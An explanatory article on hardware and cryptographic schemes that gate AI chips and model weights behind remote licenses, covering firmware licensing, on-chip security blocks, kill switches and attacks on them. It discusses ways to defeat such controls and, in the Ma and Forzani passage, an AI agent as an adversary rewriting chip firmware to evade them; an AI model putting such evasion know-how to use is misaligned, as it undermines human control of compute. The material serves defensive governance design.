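# Authorization schemes that gate access to powerful AI model weights and compute

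## What the verifier and the controller each do

Authorization schemes for AI make powerful computing hardware or a model's weights usable only while another party continues to permit it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model, so a single theft can be irreversible. Each scheme has a verifier and a controller. The verifier is a remote party, such as a regulator or the model's developer, that decides whether to allow use and issues the approval. The controller is hardware or software located with the computing hardware or weights, and it blocks their use until it has a valid approval.

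Much of the interest in these schemes comes from export controls on AI chips. Such controls rely on a government being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to do this. Other work comes from companies that want to run a valuable model on machines they do not fully control. Some components are already on sale, but most of the complete schemes exist only as designs.

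### One request and one approval

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes about as simple an exchange as these schemes allow. An AI chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero. A small circuit on the chip, which is the controller, performs some operation that the chip cannot do without, and at zero allowance it does not perform it. The circuit generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the verifier, probably by way of the chip's owner. If the verifier decides to permit use, it signs a license for that nonce and sends it back. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation then subtracts one, and when the allowance reaches zero the circuit halts until another license arrives. (The full design has thousands of these circuits on every chip, but one is enough to show the exchange.)

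A license is a signed approval for a limited amount of use or time. The verifier digitally signs it with a private key that never leaves its custody, and the circuit checks the signature with a matching public key built into the chip's wiring. A public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so an attacker who reads every transistor on the chip learns nothing that would help to forge a license. The owner can delay or discard a license, but any alteration invalidates the signature, so the messenger does not have to be honest. Licenses can therefore travel over the internet, by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device.

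The nonce stops an owner from saving one genuine license and reusing it indefinitely. Petrie calculates that with a 128-bit nonce, even after 36 trillion earlier licenses, the probability that a new request matches an old one is around 10⁻²⁵. An older design for existing chips, from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), instead gives each license a serial number and has the chip record the highest one it has used. This works only if the owner cannot rewrite the chip's memory.

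Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, in which permission to use the chip ends unless somebody renews it, so the verifier revokes permission by doing nothing. The verifier never sends an "off" signal, which would be unreliable because the chip may be in an unknown place, shielded and offline. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed AI agents, treats such licenses similarly. It has the chip check a signed budget and expiry date locally, and it rules out any design in which running the model depends on reaching the governing body at that moment.

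Designers choose whether a controller fails closed, stopping the asset when no approval comes, or fails open, letting it carry on. Petrie's firmware design fails closed, since the chip refuses all computation until it has a valid license. Ansari describes a nearly closed variant from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip still responds but falls to 1% of its performance. Failing open spares honest customers a shutdown during an outage, but it also lets anyone who can unplug a network cable defeat the scheme, at least until some other check detects them.

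### What the verifier knows about the machine

So far, the verifier has signed a random number with little information about where it came from. Getting more information requires attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the hardware and the software it is running. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center AI chip, can already produce such a report. According to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses keys onto the chip, the chip checks its firmware's signature as it starts, and a protected part of the host computer's processor then checks the chip's report.

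The standard terms come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical specifications. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates a "verifier", which only appraises the evidence, from a "relying party", which decides what to do about it. In most AI schemes one organisation does both jobs, so "verifier" here covers both.

In attestation, the nonce travels in the opposite direction. The verifier picks an unpredictable number and the machine signs it together with its report, so the verifier knows that the machine signed after receiving the number. The report may still be out of date. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it reports, and that designers can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They also note that in many cases the machine's owner must not be able to extract the signing key. Otherwise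 the owner could forge reports about hardware that does not exist.

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Under Ansari's definition, they are also hidden from the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several virtual ones) and even the hardware's owner. Such environments matter most for weights, because a processor must decrypt the weights to use them, and somebody else usually owns the processor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for working on what it calls confidential inference, a set of tools for processing encrypted data and showing that only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, describes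 the mechanics.

### What the controller withholds

In the opening exchange, the verifier grants a right to compute. The chip is fully functional, and the controller governs its owner's access to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of gate into a license, a meter that counts use, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the license runs out. The meter might count clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licenses to unlock features of a processor they own. Intel's licenses protect revenue, however, and bypassing them unlocks only a few features, whereas bypassing an AI license might give a customer the means to train a dangerous model.

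A scheme can instead withhold the key that decrypts the weights. The customer may already have the encrypted weights but can't use them without the key. Birkholz and colleagues list this among their standard uses of attestation. A device proves its state to the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or its decryption key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies this to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The adapter's owner sends a fresh challenge, and the machine returns a signed report that includes a digest of that challenge and of the public key in use on the connection. The owner sends the decryption key only after checking the report. The client, who wants to keep its input private, separately checks the same machine before submitting anything. A field in each report marks whether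 it is meant for the owner or the client, so that nobody can pass off one report as the other.

Access is harder to revoke when the verifier releases a key than when it grants a right to compute, because a license is worthless once spent but a key works for as long as the encrypted file exists. After the key is released, revocation depends on the trusted execution environment containing it and erasing it on time. If the key or the decrypted weights escape, the verifier can no longer cut off access by refusing requests.

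The remaining possibility is to withhold part of the computation itself. Petrie's security blocks come close to this. Each does a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or switching data packets to the left or right, and an attacker who destroys the block also loses that function. A developer could similarly keep some of a model's weights on its own server, so that the customer's copy is incomplete and every answer needs a contribution from that server. In either case, an attacker who removes the gate must also rebuild what it was doing. How hard that is depends on the missing piece. A two-way switch is trivial to redesign, but Petrie's proposal would require an attacker to rebuild thousands of them inside a chip without breaking anything nearby.

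### What a scheme should achieve

Petrie's security goals for chips include preventing unauthorized use and preventing abuse of the security blocks to stop legitimate users, leak their data or corrupt their results. Adding the problems of old approvals and late revocation gives five properties that apply equally well to chips and weights.

1. No use without approval. The asset does nothing valuable unless the verifier has permitted it. Petrie sets the bar at large-scale evasion, meaning 10,000 chips or more, and would tolerate the loss of a few.
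2. No reuse of an old approval. A license works once, on the chip it names, and an old attestation report does not pass for a new one.
3. Revocation within a known time. The revocation delay is the longest time for which use can continue after the verifier has decided to stop it, and somebody should be able to state it in advance.
4. Continued service for legitimate users. Network failures, lost keys and clerical errors do not shut down people who have done nothing wrong.
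5. No spying or sabotage through the gate. The verifier learns only what it needs, and nobody can use the controller to steal data, tamper with results or coerce a customer.

The third and fourth properties are in tension. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, but a chip with days left on its license can keep running for those days after the verifier decides to withdraw authorization. If the license counts work instead of time, a chip that sits idle with its power on keeps its allowance, so the verifier can determine how much computing remains but not when it will happen. A calendar expiry date would fix that if the controller had a reliable clock. Birkholz and colleagues observe that many trusted execution environments do not have one, since the only clock is outside the protected area.

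There is disagreement about how much engineering can do to secure the fifth property. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because users can prove particular facts about a workload without handing over sensitive data. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about spying, but it does less to address coercion. Ansari objects that remote disablement gives a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over everyone else's infrastructure, and he doubts that better engineering alone can remove it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. But if a chip switches off when no signed authorization arrives, a party can take enforcement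 action by refusing to sign, so the rule would have to cover refusals too.

### Who might attack it

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, which can include an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. These adversaries differ greatly in what they possess.

Licensing works best against a thief or smuggler, who has the chip but no right to the verifier's approval. Stolen chips would stop working when their allowance ran out, and someone would have to file false applications to keep smuggled ones running. The machine's owner is harder to guard against because they possess it lawfully and have unlimited time and a stream of genuine approvals to study. O'Gara and colleagues note that designers have mostly built chip security to protect the user, who in this case may be the attacker.

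An insider can make the controller useless before it ships. Petrie's firmware proposal mentions an employee of the chip's manufacturer who plants a back door or produces modified firmware with a genuine signature. A state can do this too, and can also take chips apart in specialised laboratories. Ansari thinks the laboratory work is less dangerous because editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them, while a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing affects a whole production run. He would accept hardware on which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. Petrie is mainly concerned about an adversary somewhat less capable than a state, such as a secret project with a billion dollars and good hardware engineers.

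Someone who steals the verifier's private key can sign unlimited licenses that every controller will accept, without touching the chips. *Resourced Authority* concludes that governing authority actually resides in the signing key. The usual defence is a threshold scheme, which divides a secret or a signing power among n holders so that any k of them can use it but fewer cannot. Petrie's example requires signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. A threshold scheme makes theft harder, but it also lets any n − k + 1 holders block a license by withholding their signatures. If all n must sign, a single holder can stop every chip this way.

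In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) criticize earlier hardware proposals for focusing on people who should not have the chip and overlooking a frontier model that runs on it with its user's full permission. Their adversary can be an AI agent, a malicious human or both. Because the agent can execute code, rewrite the chip's low-level programs and interact with the operating system, Ma and Forzani put the controls in circuitry that no software can address. They also assume that neither the model nor a human accomplice can alter that circuitry. This assumption is plausible for a program but much less so for a human with a laboratory. Their evidence comes from simulations of a chip slowing down under the controls, which do not test the assumption.

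### Does an attacker have to defeat both parts?

The scheme requires both the verifier and the controller to agree before anyone can use the asset, but when the asset is only a right to compute, an attacker needs to defeat just one of them. If the attacker has the signing key, the controller will still work correctly, but it will find the forged licenses valid and unlock. Disabling the controller also works, because the verifier's refusals then have no effect.

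Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating the verifier and an independent 10% chance of defeating the controller. If the attacker had to defeat both, the attack would succeed 1% of the time. If defeating either were enough, it would succeed 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time, which is worse than the 10% risk of relying on one part alone. A saboteur who wants to block permitted use also has to disable only one part, because permission requires both. Petrie lists destroying the signing keys as an attack in its own right because it would permanently disable every chip.

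The other two kinds of gate change how much an attacker must do. If the verifier has to release a decryption key, an attacker who breaks into a machine before the release finds only encrypted weights and must still obtain the key. Once a legitimate machine has received the key, breaking into that machine is enough. If the gate withholds part of the computation, disabling the controller leaves an asset that does not work, and the attacker must rebuild the missing part or get it from whoever holds it.

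## Licenses enforced by chip firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs beneath everything a chip's owner installs. A chipmaker can update it after selling the chip, so a license check could be added to AI chips already in data centers. In these schemes, the firmware is the controller and a regulator is the verifier. Petrie's 2024 design is the most detailed version and builds on several less detailed proposals.

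### From a stream of keys to a license file

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, described an early version of this idea in *Crypto-fed computation*. His chips would have locks built into the hardware, and without a steady supply of cryptographic keys, they would slow to a small fraction of their normal speed or stop computing. Aguirre wrote that this was not his area of expertise and offered sketches rather than a design. In one, the chip spends tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet, which lets an outsider track its usage on a public ledger, but he was unsure how the chip could confirm that a payment had gone through. In another, the chip exchanges signed messages with a separate device that grants or refuses each request.

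His simplest sketch needs no signatures. The designer picks a text string and a set of secret random numbers, combines the string with each number, and runs each result through SHA-256, a standard function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The chip's hardware stores the outputs, and the verifier keeps the secret numbers. To permit a certain amount of work, the verifier releases one number. The chip repeats the calculation, finds the matching output, allows the work and permanently disables that output. Because each number works only once, someone who steals the verifier's list gains only a finite amount of computing. However, the factory has to fix a limit on how much the chip can ever compute.

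In a January 2024 report for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea into a proposal to put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where the rules required an operating license, the chip would also need a current one from the manufacturer or a regulator. They expected early versions to arrive as firmware updates for chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. Hardware that reveals tampering, and later hardware that resists it, would follow after 18 months to four years of work by leading firms.

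Ten days later, RAND published an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, covers the export-control goals such mechanisms could serve, the attacks they might face and the protections against them. The paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that would "exempt items" from export-control categories that would otherwise cover them. The commercial reasoning is that a chip with the mechanism might be legal to sell where a chip without it is not.

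Petrie took up the proposal later in 2024 because both reports were broad surveys that didn't detail any one design. He wanted the simplest version that could work on any maker's chip within a year. He also wanted the license files to keep the same format when better hardware arrived, so that a regulator would have to set up its approval process only once.

### Why the licensing is "offline"

"Offline" here means that the chip needs no connection while it works, though a remote regulator still has to approve every license. A company with air-gapped chips, which have no link to any outside network, would collect their device IDs and send them to the regulator, and Petrie suggests using email or a web portal for this. The regulator could ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for, and it would return a batch of small signed files for the company to load. The chips can then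 run for days or weeks without a connection.

Petrie would keep the chipmaker out of decisions about who gets a license, because a company that dislikes bad publicity has a reason not to refuse its own customers. The chipmaker could still distribute approved licenses from its existing servers, so the regulator would not have to run its own.

### What the chip does with a license

Each license applies to one chip, has an ID number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces a processor. Petrie chose cycles over finer measures of work because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. A cycle count doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or doing something harmless, but this design only has to turn chips on or off.

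The control flow runs as follows.

1. The chip performs a secure boot, in which it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Altered firmware does not start.
2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. It checks that the device ID matches the chip, that the license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for example) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
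3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses all computation until it gets one that does.
4. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID as used and then adds its allowance to a meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the search for a license.

If the power fails between the two actions in step 4, the owner loses a license. In the reverse order, the same failure could let the owner use the same license twice.

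Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. He gives no clock speed, but at 2 GHz the license would last 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days, so a chip that ran all year would need about 63 of them. The owner also loses any unused cycles when the chip powers off, so restarting after one day of use forfeits nearly five days of permitted use. Saving the balance would require memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner cannot, and such memory is hard to obtain.

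The firmware file contains the regulator's public key, which the chip uses to verify the regulator's signature on a license. The manufacturer signs the file, which prevents an owner from substituting their own key. This gives the manufacturer more power than Petrie's division of roles suggests. The regulator may decide who gets a license, but anyone who can sign firmware can release a version that accepts a different key or skips the license check.

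### Remembering which licenses are spent

The obvious way to cheat is to reuse a license, and preventing this depends on where the chip stores its record of used license IDs. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place because the owner can usually write to it. If the chip signs the record, the owner can't edit it but can still restore an earlier copy, which has a valid signature and doesn't list the latest license.

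Petrie prefers eFuse memory, which is made of tiny links that the chip can blow but never restore. Chips already use such fuses to store the lowest firmware version they will accept. But Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. Recording each new license blows at least one more fuse, so a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept at most 100 licenses in its lifetime. If each license lasts 5.8 days, they would run out after about 19 months of continuous use.

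His remedy is to make each license larger. For a five-year working life, 100 fuses would require licenses of about 18 days each, and 30 fuses would require about two months. A regulator that decides to stop a chip then has to wait longer for the chip's license to run out. Larger licenses also don't fix the problem of restarts. Every restart discards the current balance and needs a new license, so 100 fuses allow only 100 restarts. After that, the chip would never run again, even for a lawful owner.

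Alternatively, the chip can keep no record and request a new approval each time it starts and whenever its allowance runs out. A nonce prevents old approvals from being reused. Petrie's later hardware design uses this method, which he had already treated in 2024 as the fallback for chips without suitable memory.

Fresh requests use up no fuses, but they make chips depend much more on the regulator being available. A data center with a local record can restart after a power loss on licenses it already holds, while under fresh requests every chip needs a new approval before it can do anything. At an air-gapped site, somebody has to carry thousands of requests out and as many approvals back. Petrie notes that a regulator could sign requests from pre-authorized chips immediately, which solves the problem for sites with a connection. A local record suits an isolated site better, provided the record's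 memory is secure and the site seldom restarts its chips.

### Attacks on the firmware, the meter and the keys

An owner who could install different firmware would escape the licensing scheme. Secure boot blocks altered firmware, but it accepts genuine versions from before the licensing update because their signatures are still valid. Petrie proposes rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase and rejects anything older. Someone has to raise that number when installing the licensing firmware, and Petrie wants an attestation report from the chip proving that this was done. A flaw in any later release creates the same problem, because chips that have not moved past that release can keep running it indefinitely, even after the manufacturer publishes a fix.

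For chips already sold, the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law or, failing that, making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Such pressure works on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but not on a smuggler who already has a large stock, because those chips will keep running the old firmware. The scheme is therefore much stronger for chips that leave the factory with licensing installed and the minimum firmware version already raised.

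A cloned device ID would let one license serve thousands of chips. An ID that is very hard to change defends against this. A chip that lacks such an ID could generate a random one and store it in secure memory.

Tampering with the meter is harder to prevent, since an attacker with physical access might interfere with the wires that carry its signals. Petrie follows Kulp and colleagues in recommending that the chip take several readings, perhaps from the different clocks that an AI chip probably has, and compare them. A mismatch has to bring a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license, or the attacker could keep trying until the readings agreed.

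His answers are less detailed for two related attacks, in which the owner uses the chip without triggering the comparison between meter and allowance, or disables the part that halts the chip. He recommends tying the comparison to operations that happen often and are difficult to switch off. He says only that protecting the halting mechanism will depend on how the manufacturer builds it. This is a large gap in the argument, and later designs try to close it with redundant hardware checks.

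A leaked regulator key would do more damage than the theft of Aguirre's list of secret numbers, because a thief could use the key to keep forging licenses, while the list would release only a fixed amount of computing. Petrie's safeguard is to have several regulators sign each license. The manufacturer could also issue firmware containing a new public key, but an owner with a supply of forged licenses would have no reason to install it.

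Petrie concedes that the firmware version is still vulnerable to physical attack, but he worries less about methods that need expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip than about cheap ones. Unannounced inspections would help, since an inspector can check that the chips are still there and that nobody has opened them. CNAS cautions that makers of current products do not usually design the security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware. A blog post by struct (2024) compares the CNAS and RAND proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films they have bought.

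### Hoarded licenses

Some owners could get around a future shutdown by requesting licenses honestly, leaving some unused, and using those after the regulator stopped issuing more. Aguirre noted that a chip might "over request" keys and save up credits, but he thought this was quite possible to prevent.

If a chip has just started one license and holds m others, each good for d days of running, it can continue for (m + 1) × d days after the regulator's decision. With Petrie's example license, a chip running at 2 GHz with nine more in reserve could continue for 58 days.

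Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to require proof that licenses have been used before it issues more. The chip would produce an attestation report showing which licenses it has used, and the regulator would replace only those. An owner could not fake use by loading licenses early, because a loaded license starts to run down and loses its remaining balance when the chip next powers off. The regulator can therefore choose a limit m in advance and know that a chip never holds more.

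But m can't be zero at a site that needs to keep running through a delay in delivery. Petrie doesn't specify m, saying only that it should ease the burden on owners while preserving the ability to halt chips in an emergency. His example license also has no expiry date, so an owner could still switch off a chip that holds its full reserve and turn it back on a year later.

If each approval must answer a fresh request from the chip, an owner can't collect approvals in advance. A running chip can still use whatever remains of its current allowance.

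### Could it run on existing chips?

Petrie bases his argument that current hardware would suffice mainly on one passage in NVIDIA's product brief for the H100. The passage describes a security component that authenticates the chip's firmware before it boots and provides rollback protection. Rollback protection requires secure storage for the minimum version number, so Petrie infers that the H100 must also have secure non-volatile memory. These are the features he rates as highly important. He rates attestation, duplicate meters and tamper protection as of medium importance.

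The inference is reasonable, but, as Petrie acknowledges, it does not show how much of that memory is free, and the fuse arithmetic shows how much depends on that amount. The passage also does not establish whether H100 firmware can reliably count cycles and halt the chip against its owner's wishes. In a later essay, *How to not build AGI*, published by Keep the Future Human, Aguirre makes the broader claim that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls.

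Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months to develop and a sturdier version six months, with deployment possible within a year. He thought this was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put on some graphics chips in 2021, because a license check does not need to recognize what kind of program is running. He also said the estimate was hard to make without details that chipmakers do not publish.

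No public implementation of offline licensing on an AI chip is known, and in May 2025 O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, still presented it as something for the future. Fist (2024) describes the closest demonstration, from November 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and the security startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. It controlled access to the model but did not restrict what else the chip could run, so it did not test the meter or the halting mechanism. Petrie's estimates remain untested, but the lack of an implementation is only weak evidence against them, since no government has required a chipmaker to try.

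### Intel On Demand

Intel built much of the machinery for such licenses for a different purpose, selling optional features in its server processors. It announced the scheme as Software Defined Silicon in 2021, according to TechSpot, and later renamed it Intel On Demand. The features were accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as moving data or balancing network traffic. Customers could unlock them permanently or pay according to use.

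The process closely resembles Petrie's. In *platform/x86*, his description of the Linux driver, David Box of Intel explains that the customer first installs a key certificate in the processor's non-volatile memory. The processor uses that key to authenticate an activation file, which turns on the new feature. According to Intel's documentation (2022), each license carries its own 64-bit ID and the number of a specific processor. The processor counts how long each feature runs, by default in one-second units, and can sign reports of its license records and meter readings.

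Intel also had to deal with the limits of secure memory. Its processors raise warnings when their license memory reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates it can take, and they cap the number of licensing operations between restarts. They also count failed attempts up to a threshold, and a power cycle resets the count. Petrie expected similar problems with fuses.

The two schemes enforce licenses differently. A Xeon without an On Demand license still works as a processor, whereas Petrie's chip does nothing without a license, so Intel never had to risk shutting down a customer's whole machine because of a lost file. A one-time On Demand license is permanent and cannot be revoked. Intel's usage counters count up so that it can charge customers for what they have used, while Petrie's meter counts down and stops the chip at zero. On Demand is good evidence that a large chipmaker can ship processor-specific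 licenses, metering and attestation in commercial hardware, but it is weak evidence that they would withstand a determined owner, because anyone who defeated them had little to gain.

Intel's On Demand program now appears to be over. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux news site Phoronix, reports in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that Intel archived the project's software repository in November 2025 and removed most of the project's documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that On Demand shipped with the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon but is missing from Xeon 6. Both outlets infer from these signs that the program has ended, and neither quotes an announcement from Intel.

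Customers objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the product ever caught on. Neither outlet blames a security failure. AI chip licenses would offer buyers even less, since they add no features and can disable the whole chip. Supporters suggest that export policy could provide the missing incentive. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might accept the mechanism if it let them sell to customers the rules would otherwise exclude, and CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department promise access to export markets in advance to firms that build the required security features.

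## Thousands of license checks built into one chip

The firmware scheme in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) has single points of failure. For example, an attacker who disables the mechanism that halts the chip no longer needs a license. In September 2025, Petrie instead proposed building thousands of independent security blocks into each new AI chip, each with its own license check. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who normally need to succeed only once, because they would have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the chip.

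### The cycle inside each block

Each block runs its own cycle of nonce, signed license and falling allowance, starting from zero whenever the chip powers on. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces and delivers each license to the right block. NVIDIA's chips already contain processors that might do this. The processor needs little protection because it can withhold licenses but can't forge them.

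Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing what a block does, so they can put blocks where signals have time to spare and the extra circuitry need not slow the chip down. They routinely include circuits from other companies, and Petrie expects them to add security blocks the same way, although he concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block per day, the verifier would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would have to produce about 230,000. That is a heavy load for keys that are supposed to stay in secure hardware under the control of several parties.

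### Why an "off" signal is not enough

A stop command may never reach a chip that is hidden or offline, and the operator may block a command that can reach the site. Forzani (2026) ran into this problem in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* while building a switch that waits for a trigger. A trusted monitor sends a 64-byte message, and a circuit on the chip authenticates it with a stored secret key before disabling or slowing computation.

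Forzani implemented the circuit in hardware-description code for two small GPU designs (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models). The circuit accepted genuine messages and rejected replayed ones. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, and the module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Forzani also tried disguising the trigger as ordinary sentences, but a statistical test could detect them, and the decoding step had a recognizable pattern of activity. An operator who can recognize the trigger can discard it, and the chip will keep running.

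If permission expires instead, an operator who blocks messages only cuts off the new licenses the chip needs to keep running. Expiring licenses can take longer to stop a chip, because it can use up its remaining allowance first, whereas a shutdown trigger that gets through can stop it almost immediately. A chip could have both mechanisms, so that the license still expires if the trigger never arrives.

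### What 10,000 blocks would cost

The circuit that checks signatures accounts for most of each block. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used public-key method, and he cites an ECDSA circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds little, since one published design needs about 70 transistors. For NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the total is

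10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors tight for one block, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against physical attack takes up considerable space. He would expect a block to need cryptography that takes the same time whatever its input, random masking of intermediate values, and detectors for glitches, which are brief disturbances that make a circuit err. The first two mainly protect secret keys, which Petrie's main block doesn't have, but the glitch detectors are still relevant. Even if these defenses made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

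### Can a nonce repeat?

Petrie's figure of 10⁻²⁵ for the chance of a repeated nonce rests on a footnote that assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licenses per block per day and five years of use. He gives the total as 36 × 10¹² licenses, but the factors multiply to a tenth of that:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹².

His total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, the number he uses in his cost estimate. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old license is about 10⁻²⁶ with the corrected total and 10⁻²⁵ with his. Both are negligible, since even at 10⁻²⁵, a block that generated a million nonces a second would take about 300 billion years, on average, to produce a match.

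This assumes the numbers are truly random. If an attacker could restrict the generator to a billion values, there would be far more old licenses than possible nonces, and repeats would be common. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so the output stays unpredictable as long as one independent source does.

### What an attacker has to change

If a chip holds a secret key, its owner can try to extract the key, perhaps by imaging the circuits or measuring their power use. Petrie's main block contains only the public key, so it has no secret to extract. He prefers to fix this key in the wiring during fabrication because if the factory wrote the key into memory later, someone could install the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

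The attacker therefore has to change how the blocks behave, and doing this physically could damage the chip. If each attempt to alter a block succeeds 99.9% of the time and any failure ruins the chip, the probability of altering all 10,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Even an attacker with 99.99% reliability would succeed on only about 37% of chips.

Cost is another obstacle. Petrie's main adversary has a budget of $1 billion. Spread over 10,000 chips, that allows $100,000 per chip, but only $10 per block if each chip has 10,000 blocks. His more ambitious threat model is a state that openly attacks chips it possesses and could have a much larger budget. The state may also have secret knowledge of cryptographic weaknesses or influence over manufacturing.

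The features of advanced chips are already too fine for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve, and Petrie suggests several ways to make each alteration harder still. Designers could place the security transistors right beside those that do the block's useful work, so that a careless edit breaks both. They could also duplicate the allowance counter within a block and put some blocks in hard-to-reach layers of the chip's stacked memory.

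Petrie writes at one point that an attacker would have to defeat every block and at another that they would have to defeat the majority. An attacker who wants to use only part of a chip might need to defeat far fewer. If one processing unit and its route to memory depend on only 50 blocks, defeating those 50 could be worthwhile. The guarantee therefore depends on the least protected useful part of the chip. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to check that several blocks control every path for computation and data.

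Redundancy also helps less against attacks that do no damage when they fail, because the attacker can try again. To counter glitching, Petrie proposes randomizing the timing of checks across blocks and having detectors reset the allowance when they sense interference. CASA's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* describes how researchers working with CASA, a security research centre in Bochum, Germany, evaded the voltage and clock sensors on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure. They put the chips into a sleep state while cryptographic keys remained in memory. The result suggests that Petrie should not count on every detector working, although it does not show that the same attack would unlock an AI chip.

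### Flaws that all the blocks share

Thousands of identical blocks can have the same mistake. Let q be the probability that they share a flaw that defeats them all, p the probability of defeating one block without such a flaw, and n the number of blocks the attacker needs. If the separate attempts are independent, the overall probability of success is

q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

Adding blocks makes the second term very small but doesn't change q, the chance of a shared flaw. If q is 1%, the risk can't fall below 1%, even with a million blocks. The flaw might be in the license-checking logic, the random number generator or ECDSA itself, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

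Petrie therefore wants several kinds of block on each chip, with different layouts and cryptography. If an attacker had to defeat four designs, each with an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all four were flawed would be 0.01%. The flaws are unlikely to be fully independent, however, since the designs might come from the same engineers and share a power supply. Using several kinds of block also makes accidental shutdown more likely, because the chip works properly only if every kind authorizes it.

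### Three alternative blocks

In one of Petrie's variants, the block forms each nonce from its own ID and a counter of used licenses instead of a random number. It stores the counter in antifuses, which, like eFuses, can each be changed only once. Five years of daily licenses require 1,825 changes, so Petrie allows 2,000 bits, which leaves 175 licenses for restarts. An attacker who can disable the high-voltage supply that writes the antifuses might keep the counter from advancing and get the chip to accept an old license again.

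Another variant replaces public-key cryptography with AES-256, in which both sides hold the same secret key. This protects against a quantum attack on ECDSA. The quantum-resistant public-key methods that might replace ECDSA are still under review. The block keeps a 256-bit key in antifuses and uses it to check the verifier's response to a random nonce. Petrie estimates that tens of thousands of such blocks would fit in less than 1% of a modern AI chip. But each block now holds a secret that an attacker could try to extract, so the CASA result is directly relevant. Giving each block a different key limits the damage from one extraction, but the verifier must then keep a copy of every key, or ten billion keys for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each.

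The last variant uses no cryptography. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, someone programs each block with 10,000 secret bits and gives the verifier a copy. A random nonce picks out 50 positions, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions. Every license reveals some of the secret, so Petrie assumes monthly licenses, with about 100 in total over five years to allow for some restarts, which reveal at most 5,000 bits.

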